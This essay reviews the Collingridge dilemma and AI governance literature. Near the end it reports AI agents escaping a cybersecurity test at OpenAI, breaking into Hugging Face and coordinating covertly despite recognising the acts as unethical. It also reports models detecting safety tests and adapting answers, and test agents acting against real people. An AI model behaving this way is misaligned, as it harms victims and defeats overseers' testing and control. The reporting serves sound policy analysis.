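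Parson also chose his cases after he knew how they had turned out, and he does not present them as a sample or his groups as a complete classification. The groups can be hard to apply without hindsight. CFCs, for example, must have looked like a clear example of a familiar risk until scientists discovered that they could damage the ozone layer, which put them in the difficult group. Leaded petrol could go in either group, since lead was a known poison but most doctors learned only later what very small amounts of it do.

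His groups are therefore better for explaining past cases than for predicting new ones. A regulator can use them to ask whether a technology has familiar risks, but the answer may be wrong because some of the risks may not be known yet, which is also why the question is important. The two conditions, especially control, seem more reliable than the groups because people can usually find out who has authority over a technology and who would resist its use.

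### Parson's proposals

Parson expected difficult cases to become more common, and he proposed changes on both sides of the dilemma. To improve knowledge, he wanted risk assessors to consider more speculative possibilities, including how people might want to use a new capability. They would map out how harm could happen and state their uncertainty, without waiting for the standard of proof a scientific journal requires. Assessors working this way might have taken the 1922 warning about leaded petrol more seriously, but they would also raise many false alarms.

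He thought governments should improve control by being more willing to act before they know exactly what to do. They could step in early in a technology's development, restrict some research or ban certain uses in advance. His example was a gene-editing kit that hobbyists could buy for about $200. Once thousands of people have one at home, a government can do little to control how the kits are used. The 2026 virus policy is this kind of early control, but it would not cover hobbyists. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require new legislation, because the ban applies only to federally funded research.

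Parson wanted regulators to be able to tighten, loosen or redirect controls as they learn, since early controls will often be wrong. Frequent adjustment requires expertise, so he would give more power to technical bodies and somewhat less to elected ones. He recognised that this raises problems of accountability and democratic legitimacy.

Collingridge wanted to spread power more widely. An expert body with the power to set limits on lead could have acted faster than Congress, but in 1930 its members would probably have deferred to Robert Kehoe. The vetoes Collingridge favoured would have given Kehoe's critics more influence but also made the rules slower to change.

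## How writers on AI took up the dilemma and what they left out

Parson's 2016 list of technologies that governments would struggle to control already included artificial intelligence, and writers on AI governance now often cite the dilemma. They usually take only the dilemma from Collingridge, often in a sentence or two near the start of a paper. They then propose their own solutions, such as faster rules, better forecasts or early preparation. Few mention his advice to choose technologies that people can still correct, and fewer still discuss who gains when a technology is hard to change.

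### How the dilemma reached AI

The dilemma reached writing on AI partly through the field of responsible innovation. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), a paper on designing data-driven technology responsibly, calls the dilemma well known in that field and cites a 2013 work by Owen, Bessant and Heintz. Azure Forum's *Emerging AI governance for international security* credits the idea to technology studies. Its example is the open datasets that gave computer vision researchers new topics to study but also brought harmful biases.

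The dilemma changed slightly along this route. *Ethical Assurance* attaches Collingridge's name to a problem that Raji and colleagues described in 2020. Developers find it hard to identify the harms of their own systems before release, and after release they may be unable to trace a problem to its source. The first half is Collingridge's prediction horn, but the second concerns diagnosis rather than control. A bank that knows exactly which part of its lending software caused unfair refusals still faces the control horn if the software is ruinously expensive to replace. A bank that can replace its software in a day does not face it, even if it never learns what went wrong.

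Lawyers brought the dilemma to AI together with the pacing problem, the lag of law and regulation behind technical change. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, keep the two ideas separate, writing that policymakers face the dilemma and that slow legal institutions make it worse. *The Moral Check* (2026) merges them, citing Collingridge's book as a source for the pacing problem. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that AI makes the dilemma worse for four reasons, only the first of which is about pace: developers revise AI rapidly, its workings are opaque, it spreads across many sectors, and its failures can cascade from one system to another.

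The pacing problem and the dilemma can occur separately. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, mentions that maritime law long defined a ship as "manned" and that many countries make it a crime to leave a car unattended. Such rules don't suit autonomous ships and cars, but legislators can see what is wrong and amend them, so this is a pacing problem without a Collingridge dilemma. Leaded petrol was nearly the reverse, because officials reviewed it fairly promptly, within about three years of its going on sale, but lacked evidence of harm.

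If the law is too slow, a government can try to speed it up. But if evidence of harm arrives only after a technology has become entrenched, even a legislature that can pass a bill in a week will have to wait for the evidence, and changing the technology will then be just as expensive as it would be under a slower legislature.

Some critics of early regulation also treat the two problems as nearly the same. They read the dilemma as an argument for the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form forbids a new technology until its developers prove that it will do no harm. But Collingridge thought nobody could show in advance that a decision was right, so he would hardly have required such proof.

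Short popular accounts probably also helped the dilemma spread. Morozov (2012) wrote *The Collingridge Dilemma* in reply to a question from the website Edge about contributors' favourite explanations. He introduced Collingridge as an obscure academic, applied the dilemma to drones and facial recognition, and quoted a sentence from Collingridge's book that begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The Azure Forum commentary quotes the same sentence, as do Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*. They may not have found it through Morozov, but the repetition suggests that the sentence is much better known than the rest of the book.

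Morozov did mention a remedy, writing that Collingridge wanted to solve the dilemma mostly by urging people to exert more control over the social life of a technology. This is not exactly wrong, given the title of Collingridge's book, but it leaves out his distinctive idea of choosing technologies that people could still control later. Someone who knew only Morozov's version could easily take the remedy for a general call to regulate early.

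### Governance and safety

The dilemma now appears in very different kinds of work on AI governance. Carvão and colleagues use it to introduce a tool for scoring policy proposals. In an earlier essay for Just Security, *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, Chesterman uses it to explain why governments hesitate to regulate. Rost's *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) applies it to the possibility that AI systems might one day be able to suffer. It also appears in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which argues that the knowledge people need to act on a moral problem is often spread so widely that no one person has enough of it.

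Writers on AI safety seem to have taken up the dilemma less, though there are some examples. Grey and Segerie (2025) describe both horns in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Atlas, in an optional note at the end of a section on accidents. The note cites no source for the dilemma and mentions no remedy. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists Collingridge's book in its references. Yao (2025) relies on the dilemma much more in *The Alignment Trap*, using it as the starting point for an argument that nobody can make highly capable AI provably safe.

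AI safety researchers also have ideas about timing that did not come from Collingridge. One is differential technological development, which recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that improve safety. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The approach addresses part of Collingridge's problem, because a safeguard developed early may be ready by the time people need it. However, someone has to judge in advance which technologies are dangerous, and Collingridge doubted that people could do this reliably.

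The textbook chapter leaves out Collingridge's theory but includes some of its ideas. Grey and Segerie describe companies that neglect safety because their competitors do, which resembles Collingridge's account of competition. They describe tobacco companies that learned their product caused cancer and funded campaigns to deny it, much as the lead industry protected its own product. They also describe people who come to rely on AI for so many mental tasks that going back becomes practically impossible, which is a kind of entrenchment. But they present these as separate risks, so a student could learn many of the reasons technologies become hard to change without connecting any of them to the dilemma.

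### What the citing passages contain

The following table compares how eleven works on AI treat the dilemma in the passages that discuss it. It is a reading of selected works and does not show how common each treatment is in the literature. Some of the works discuss power or flexibility elsewhere without linking either to Collingridge.

| Work | Gives both horns? | Mentions Collingridge's remedy? | Mentions who gains from inflexibility? | Conclusion or use |
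|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethical Assurance* | Prediction only; the other half is about tracing harms | No | No | Developers should keep reflecting and consult the people affected |
| Just Security | Yes | Yes, as flexible or reversible decisions | No | The remedy is promising but may come too late |
| Grey and Segerie | Yes | No | No | Late control is difficult, costly and disruptive |
| Yao | Yes | No | No | Nobody can guarantee the safety of highly capable AI |
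| Eguiluz and colleagues | Yes | Partly, as adaptive regulation | No | The EU's AI law is a good answer to the dilemma |
| *The Science Fiction Science Method* | Yes | Partly, as agile regulation | No | Researchers should run experiments on future technologies |
| Rost | Yes | No | No | Countries should prepare for AI sentience now |
| Carvão and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Policymakers need better ways to compare proposals |
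| Chesterman | Yes | No | No | The dilemma helps people think about when to act |
| *The Moral Check* | Yes | No | No | AI is moving faster than moral and institutional oversight |
| *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* | Yes | No | No | The dilemma identifies a timing problem but does not explain it |

Ten of the eleven pieces state both horns of the dilemma. Only the Just Security essay clearly describes Collingridge's preference for flexible or reversible decisions, and it objects that this risks acting too late. The objection is fair against a government that promises to correct a mistake later without checking whether it will be able to. But Collingridge wanted people to check before deciding, and to prefer an option they could still undo.

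None of the passages connects the dilemma to the people who benefit when a technology is hard to change. This is most surprising in Chesterman's case, because his main subject is power. He complains that Maas uses the word "we" more than 400 times in a book on AI governance, although a few private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. In the Just Security essay, he argues that those best placed to regulate AI tend to be the least keen to do it. Yet in both works he treats the dilemma as a problem of timing and discusses power separately.

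Collingridge treated timing and power together, since he thought experts, planners and competing firms helped to make technologies rigid. Parson kept part of this idea in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, where he argues that groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct control. Leaving these groups out changes the advice. If timing is the only difficulty, a government needs to find the right moment to act. But there may be no such moment if powerful companies are also part of the difficulty, because they can resist control while the technology is young as well as when it is old. According to the Just Security essay, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine learning models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022.

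The omissions also affect how people judge Collingridge. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* says his dilemma identifies a timing problem without explaining why the knowledge is missing. This is true of the two-sentence version, but Collingridge did try to explain it in his accounts of the hedging circle and of dogmatic experts, though people may well find these explanations incomplete.

### Regulation that can adapt

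Eguiluz and colleagues say Collingridge favoured "proactive governance mechanisms that adapt to new evidence". They think the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has such mechanisms. Their main example is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where developers can train and test a system before selling it. Officials advise developers and can suspend or end a trial if it reveals a serious danger to health, safety or rights. When the paper came out, the Act required every member state to have a sandbox by August 2026.

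Adaptive regulation is a useful part of Collingridge's remedy, but it does not keep the technology itself adaptable. While a trial lasts, a sandbox is close to his idea of small steps. A hospital that tests a diagnostic system on one ward can return to its old procedure the following week. If fifty hospitals then bought the system, stopped training staff to do the work themselves and reorganised their records around it, the law might remain easy to amend, but the hospitals would find it very hard to comply with an amendment that restricted the system. Collingridge would have wanted someone to ask, before the hospitals bought it, how they would manage without it.

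The paper's historical examples also fit its argument less well than they seem to. The drug thalidomide caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, but the American law requiring stricter drug trials came after the scandal. In aviation, a passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure in 1959, compared with a recent figure of about 1 in 29 million for the United States or the EU. But aviation rules became stricter over several decades, while the industry grew. Both cases are good evidence that strict rules can make an established industry safer, which counts against the control horn, but they are weaker evidence that governments should regulate before they know what the harms are.

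### Preparing for AI sentience

Rost scored 31 countries and other jurisdictions on how well prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, meaning systems that can feel pleasure or suffering. The United Kingdom came first with 49 points out of 100, and none did better than "Partially Prepared". Rost uses the dilemma to argue that societies should build the necessary institutions now, while AI designs and rules are still flexible, rather than wait for proof of consciousness.

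The dilemma alone cannot support this conclusion. Its prediction horn implies that people who act early may not know what to do. A country that passed a detailed law on the rights of AI systems today could easily protect the wrong ones, and might also find the rights hard to withdraw. Rost leaves out Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to reverse, which would strengthen the case. The index mostly measures a society's ability to respond, including its research, the readiness of its professions and the adaptability of its institutions. A government can set up an advisory committee or a training course quite cheaply, and can close it if it turns out to be useless. Collingridge's theory therefore supports this kind of preparation, but gives reasons to be careful about permanent legal changes.

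Sentience may also not fit the dilemma's pattern, because wider use of AI may not settle whether it is conscious, whereas the pollution from cars became easier to measure as more people drove them. Rost describes how two groups of researchers applied the same theory of consciousness to current AI systems and reached different conclusions, and cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that rival theories may leave the question undecidable. If so, people might never reach a date *K* by which they know enough to justify acting. This strengthens the argument against waiting for proof, but it also weakens Collingridge's remedy, because people cannot correct a mistake about sentience if they cannot discover it.

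### Forecasting by experiment

*The Science Fiction Science Method* offers early prediction as one of two ways out of the dilemma, but does not mention there that Collingridge thought the search for such predictions hopeless. Its method is to put people in a simulation of a future technology, vary the conditions and measure what they do. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world about whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot avoid a crash. Earlier experiments with written scenarios had found that people wanted cars that would save as many lives as possible when they thought as citizens, but cars that would put passengers first when they thought as customers.

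These findings are useful, but they are not the kind of knowledge Collingridge thought was missing. According to the paper, driverless cars could change how cities use land and how people commute, and behavioural experiments are poorly suited to studying such effects. Changes in land use and commuting were among the most important effects of the ordinary car. Participants can say how they feel about a dilemma a researcher describes, but they cannot reveal a harm that depends on millions of people adopting a technology over thirty years. Researchers studying attitudes to motoring in 1908 could not have asked about leaded petrol, because nobody had invented it yet.

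Forecasters can also misjudge the technology itself. Grey and Segerie report that in mid-2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best AI model would score 12.7 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3 percent. Predicting a single number one year ahead is much easier than predicting what a technology will do to society.

Still, Collingridge's "hopeless" is too strong. An experiment can be worth doing even if it predicts nothing precisely, because it may reveal a possible harm that nobody had thought of. Suppose researchers had tested a mock social network before real ones existed, and found that users kept comparing themselves unfavourably with others. They could not have said how many teenagers this would affect, but the designers would have had a reason to try other designs while changing the design cost almost nothing. Experiments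 of this kind can bring *K* forward for some harms. But *L*, the date after which change is slow and expensive, still matters because other harms will come as a surprise.

### An attempt to prove it

Yao calls *The Alignment Trap* a formalization of the dilemma for AI. The argument starts from the idea that people tolerate a disaster less the more damage it could do. Let *C* be an AI system's capability and *D* the damage it could cause, which grows with *C*. The acceptable probability of a catastrophe, *P*, then follows a rule such as:

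*P* is proportional to 1/*D*^α, where α is at least 1

If α is 1 and the possible damage grows tenfold, people will accept only a tenth of the previous probability. Yao also defines an alignment error, ε, which can be the share of inputs on which the system does something harmful. As capability grows without limit, the acceptable probability falls towards zero, and Yao concludes that the permitted ε must also fall to zero. In the rest of the paper, Yao argues that nobody can achieve or verify such precision.

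The conclusion does not quite follow from the stated assumptions. Yao counts any harmful output as an error, but reserves "catastrophe" for harm above a threshold. A system could make small mistakes on 1 percent of inputs and have no chance of causing a catastrophe. The permitted error would then never have to fall below 1 percent. To rule this out, the theorem would also have to assume that every level of error brings some risk of catastrophe.

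A more basic difficulty is that this part of the argument is about how safe a powerful system must be, which has little to do with Collingridge's dilemma about when people can act. It leaves out when people learn about a harm and how hard it is to change an established technology. Collingridge's remedy could also change the result, because the damage from a mistake depends partly on how long the mistake lasts. If people could detect a failure and stop the system quickly, *D* would grow more slowly and they could tolerate more error. Yao may doubt that anyone could stop a very capable system in time, but that claim about control needs its own argument.

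### When one part is enough

Writers may borrow an idea for one purpose without adopting everything its author believed. Carvão and colleagues want to explain why legislators find AI proposals hard to assess, and the dilemma's two horns explain this well. Mentioning corrigible decisions would not have made the paper's scoring tool better or worse. Genus and Stirling complain about how writers on responsible innovation use Collingridge, but that complaint would be unfair to a citation like this.

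The defence is weaker when a conclusion depends on the missing part. *The Science Fiction Science Method* recommends a way out that Collingridge had specifically rejected, so it should address his reasons. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* criticises him for lacking an explanation that he did offer. In Rost's case, the omitted remedy would have helped the argument. Citations that are harmless individually can also mislead collectively. Someone who has met the dilemma only in introductions to papers on AI could reasonably think that Collingridge left people to choose between acting too early and acting too late.

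Ideas like Collingridge's remedy are also appearing under other names. *Who Can Change Course* (2026), a review of research on countries' control over their AI, describes "authoritative corrigibility", an institution's ability to turn a well-founded objection into a change in practice. This requires a way for people to record evidence of a problem and reach someone with authority over the system. That person must give a reasoned reply that others can review, and have the power to act on it, for example by modifying the system, moving to another provider or returning to a simpler process. An advisory panel is not enough if its findings never reach the people who control the contracts.

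This goes further than Collingridge, who never explained how people harmed by a decision could make anyone listen.

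## The evidence dilemma in AI policy

A government that wants to control the risks of AI can act on limited evidence, and perhaps make a bad rule, or wait for better evidence while people remain exposed to harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments set up the report after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. Both editions review research without recommending specific policies, so readers must judge which side of the dilemma is worse.

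The wording changed between the editions. In 2025, Bengio warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, and that waiting could leave society unprepared or "even make mitigation impossible". In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that early measures might be ineffective or even harmful, and that waiting could leave society vulnerable. The later wording makes early action sound slightly riskier and the effects of waiting less irreversible, though this may be no more than editing.

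The first edition illustrated the problem it described. The experts stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before the report appeared in January, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough in abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to remember that AI had improved since the experts assessed its risks.

### How it differs from Collingridge's dilemma

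The evidence dilemma closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma, especially on acting early, because in both, people have to decide before they know enough. The International AI Safety Report does not mention Collingridge in the key findings of its 2025 edition, or in the executive summary, introduction or section on policy challenges of its 2026 edition.

Collingridge thought people were ignorant of a technology's effects mainly because those effects depend on things that have not happened yet. Bengio and colleagues also describe ignorance of things that AI developers already know, such as what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did in internal tests. Developers keep much of this to themselves. A government can reduce this kind of ignorance by requiring disclosure, without having to predict anything.

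Disclosure would still leave much unknown, because tests before release do not reliably predict what a system will do in use. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still did about as well on standard tests as more reliable models, so publishing their scores would not have revealed the problem.

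The two dilemmas differ more in why waiting is a problem. In Collingridge's dilemma, people who wait lose the chance to change course cheaply, while in the evidence dilemma they are exposed to harm as they wait. The evidence dilemma is therefore about what Collingridge calls error cost, the loss while a mistake stands, whereas his own dilemma is mostly about how slow and expensive the mistake will be to fix.

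Slow evidence and entrenchment can each occur without the other. Suppose a chatbot gives bad medical advice, and researchers need a year to establish this. People suffer during that year, but the company can then correct the chatbot in an afternoon. Gathering evidence faster would help these users. Now suppose a tax office replaces its staff with an AI system that works well for ten years and then starts to fail. By then, the office no longer has anyone who can do the work. It needed to keep some trained staff while the system was working well.

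The executive summary of the 2026 edition mentions the risk of policymakers entrenching an ineffective intervention, not the risk of AI becoming entrenched. Elsewhere in the report, Bengio and colleagues describe, as separate challenges, several things that could make AI itself hard to change: a few models support applications in many sectors, fixing a problem after deployment disrupts the organisations that use the system, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. The 2025 warning that mitigation might become impossible is closer to Collingridge's argument, but its example is a sudden leap in what AI can do, which could happen before anyone had come to depend on it.

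According to *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2019), which summarises Collingridge's argument, entrenchment also gives the status quo an unfair advantage in debates about change. Someone who knows only the evidence dilemma might overlook this and expect the difficulty to end when the evidence arrives. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that poor incentives and weak coordination would persist even then, but they treat these as problems additional to the dilemma.

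### Why people draw opposite conclusions from it

Eguiluz and colleagues argue that Collingridge's dilemma comes from human decisions and institutions, so governments can and should address it through regulation. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, prof serious (2026) starts from much the same uncertainty but concludes that governments should beware of rules for speculative harms. The author, a chartered engineer who works on complex software and writes under that name, does not object to regulation in general.

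Neither dilemma can settle this disagreement, because each shows only that both choices have drawbacks. An invented example shows what else people need to know. A government is considering a rule for an AI product that may be harmful, and conclusive evidence will arrive in two years. If the product is harmless, the rule wastes £100 million a year. If it is harmful, each year without the rule costs £300 million. The total cost of a mistake also depends on how long the rule or the product would stay in place after the evidence arrived. The last column gives the chance of harm above which acting now has the lower expected cost.

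| Once the evidence arrives | Cost of an unnecessary rule (£ million) | Cost of waiting if the product is harmful (£ million) | Act now if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government can change both at once | 200 | 600 | 25% |
| The rule lasts ten more years | 1,200 | 600 | 67% |
| The harmful product lasts ten more years | 200 | 3,600 | 5% |
| Both last ten more years | 1,200 | 3,600 | 25% |

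If the chance of harm is 15 percent, the government should act now only if the product would be hard to change and the rule easy to repeal. If it is 40 percent, the government should act now unless the rule would be hard to repeal and the product easy to change. Two people can therefore agree on how likely and how serious a harm is and still give opposite advice, because one expects the rule to last and the other expects the product to last. The final row shows that a product's entrenchment alone does not justify early regulation, because if the rule would become equally entrenched, the threshold is the same as when the government can change both immediately.

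The example assumes that the rule would prevent all the harm and that the evidence will take two years whatever the government does. People in AI policy debates often disagree about the timing because some expect early rules to delay the evidence and others expect them to produce it.

### Rules that may last too long

prof serious worries that regulation could restrict the experiments people need to understand AI's risks. Uncertainty would then justify the restrictions, and the restrictions would preserve the uncertainty. In the example, the evidence might take five years to arrive instead of two, and an unnecessary rule would cost more.

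Prof serious also argues that engineers may build a rule into technical infrastructure, so that changing the rule is easier than undoing its effects. For instance, if a law required AI companies to store conversations in a particular way, they might design their databases around it, and the databases would remain after legislators repealed the law. This is Collingridge's control horn applied to regulation, although prof serious does not mention him. Established companies may also benefit from restrictions that make it harder for newcomers to compete, which would give them a reason to defend a rule that no longer serves its purpose.

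In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that regulations create categories and can freeze products and business models in place too early. A law that labels all AI used in hiring "high-risk", for example, could apply the same rules to software that converts scanned forms into text and software that rejects applicants. Narayanan and Kapoor present this risk as a reason to make regulation flexible rather than to forgo it.

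Governments sometimes undo bad rules. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that it should always have a way to read private communications. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They use this history to warn against excessive control, but it also shows that a rule about software need not be permanent. The harm done while the restrictions were in force is hard to estimate because nobody can count the products that companies never developed.

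Instead of early restrictions, prof serious proposes an observatory with enough technical expertise to watch how people use AI and detect emerging harms. It would collect reports of incidents and near misses, and pass its findings to bodies with the power to change a system or restrict its use. Reports of near misses could allow officials to act before anyone is hurt.

This would suit the chatbot, which its developer can quickly correct. It would help the tax office less, because even an excellent observatory might discover the problem only after the trained staff had left. The proposal brings forward *K*, the date when people know enough to justify acting, but it works only if *K* still comes before *L*, the date when change becomes slow and expensive. The observatory would also need data that companies may not volunteer, so it would probably need some legislation before there was much evidence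 of harm.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to obtain. They were responding to a growing number of calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047. Seventeen researchers also wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Limiting the standard to "highly committal" policies is quite close to Collingridge, since a policy that a government can easily reverse is not highly committal.

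Casper and colleagues think the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, so other developers could not learn from the incident. Some harms are also harder to study than others, and a good safety record can mislead people about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986.

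Much of the research also comes from, or is funded by, companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues compare this with earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries called for more research to delay regulation. They present a 2024 letter about AI from members of Congress alongside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against drastic action on climate change, and ask readers to guess which is which. Robert Kehoe's demand for proof that leaded petrol was dangerous is a similar case that they don't include.

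The comparison shows that people can demand evidence as a delaying tactic, but it is weaker support for the view that they are doing so now. Tobacco and climate change are famous because the danger was real. A list of such cases will leave out people who asked for more evidence about something that turned out to be harmless.

The distinction Casper and colleagues draw between substantive and process regulation is more useful. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules can supply the missing evidence.

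Casper and colleagues list 15 policies that would help produce evidence about AI. A government could require developers to register their most advanced systems, let independent experts assess them, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a system down. It could also protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues judged that, as of February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted only one, setting up an institute to study AI. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that China, the European Union and the United States had all begun to introduce measures to produce evidence faster, including safety evaluations and incident reporting.

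Voluntary disclosure may not be enough, because a company that records a danger creates evidence that someone could use against it in court. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses about this risk. A requirement to keep records would remove the advantage of not writing things down. If courts could also compare one developer's precautions with another's, each company would have a reason to keep up with the most careful.

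Outside researchers can produce evidence too, if the law protects them. To find out whether people could misuse a model, a researcher may have to get round its safeguards, which usually breaks the developer's terms of service. A "safe harbour" would protect researchers who do this responsibly from legal action and loss of access to the model.

Process rules are usually easier to reverse than bans, so they fit Collingridge's preference for corrigible decisions. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible beside the large risks that AI might pose to society. But the paperwork should be compared with how much it would reduce those risks, which could be very little if nobody competent reads the reports. They also respond to the worry that process rules will lead to stricter ones by pointing out that this would happen only if the new information persuaded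 policymakers. That is a good answer to people who fear regulation for its own sake, but a weaker one to people who fear that officials will misread the information.

Even a well-designed process rule mainly affects *K*. A register of advanced models might help a government discover a fault sooner, but it would not make a hospital less dependent on the faulty model.

Governments and companies can also decide in advance how they will respond to particular evidence. Bengio describes frameworks that trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and others that require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. People who disagree about when a danger will appear may still agree on what to do if it does. Planning ahead saves time after the evidence arrives, but someone has to think of the danger beforehand, and the tests have to detect it.

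### Preparing without a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the last column of the table above. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can use records of past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but there are no similar records or precise models for AI. Estimates therefore often vary by orders of magnitude. Their argument is close to Collingridge's view that choices about new technologies are decisions under ignorance.

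They recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. Many of these policies aim to build resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Examples include early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and better defences for computer networks. Better network defences would help protect a hospital, for instance, whether or not an attacker used AI.

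Resilience makes waiting less dangerous, so policymakers do not have to choose between it and acting early. If better defences cut the yearly harm in the example from £300 million to £100 million, the first row's threshold for acting now would rise from 25 to 50 percent. But hospitals, schools and taxpayers would pay for those defences instead of AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit in the Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up that resilience needs much investment and cooperation, and that the US government is not known for being good at either. They warn that governments that fail to prepare may later have to adopt harsher and less effective restrictions.

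Waiting while preparing is very different from simply waiting, because a government that has spent two years improving its defences will have more options when the evidence arrives. Collingridge made a similar point when he warned that options narrow as time passes.

The strategy is harder to defend when the policy is difficult to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour making AI widely available, including through open-weight models, so that defenders can use it and power is not concentrated in a few companies. They accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. A government that changed its mind could try to stop new releases, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would gain little, because widely available models are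 at most a few months behind the best. If they are right, allowing a release gives up only a few months of control, but defenders might need those months to repair a weakness that the model would help attackers find.

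## Whether AI fits the dilemma's assumptions

Collingridge developed his dilemma from technologies such as cars and power stations. It rests on four assumptions that were broadly true of them: people learned about the harms by using the technology, somebody could have changed it fairly easily early on, it went from being new to being established, and when people found a mistake, they could still correct it. AI only partly fits each of these assumptions, but this does not always make the dilemma worse.

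### Learning from use

In 2026, people learned a good deal about AI from things that went wrong. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) describes the best-known case. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research organisation METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board. Some had recognised that their actions were unethical and carried on. The agents had opened their first unauthorised channels in May, but OpenAI did not notice until mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

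A delay of about two months is short compared with the forty years between the first serious warnings about leaded petrol and Clair Patterson's paper. But a break-in has a victim who is likely to notice and complain, while harms that build up slowly often don't. Torreggiani and colleagues mention court documents indicating that social media companies knew their products were damaging young people, but juries did not reach landmark verdicts against Meta and YouTube until 2026. Using the products did produce knowledge of the harm, but the companies had that knowledge long before anyone could act on it.

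AI's effect on jobs is still unclear even though many people are trying to measure it. When the US Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment, 94.6 percent reported no change in the winter of 2023–24, and 95.7 percent did so two years later (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. This count leaves out jobs that companies stopped filling, and it may include cuts they would have made anyway. The economists used a model to estimate the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. An effect of that size is easy to miss, since the government's latest revision to its employment figures for September and October removed 78,000 jobs.

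What people learn about one model may also not apply to the next. When Haagen-Smit worked out in the 1950s how car exhaust caused smog, his chemistry also held for the following year's cars. A new AI model, however, may have different abilities and faults from the last. Suppose it takes nine months of wide use to discover a typical fault, and a developer replaces its model every six months. By the time people discovered the fault, most users would have moved to a newer model. Some faults disappear with the old model, which limits the damage they do, but others carry over or take a new form, and nobody can tell which without examining the new model. Tests before release help less than they might, because OpenAI has found that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*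 (2026).

Lessons about how people handle AI last longer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then paused their riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how they designed them. By the start of October they were able to resume most of the work. These precautions should remain useful when the institute tests a different model. The episode was a good example of a corrigible decision, partly because hardly anyone depended on the tests continuing.

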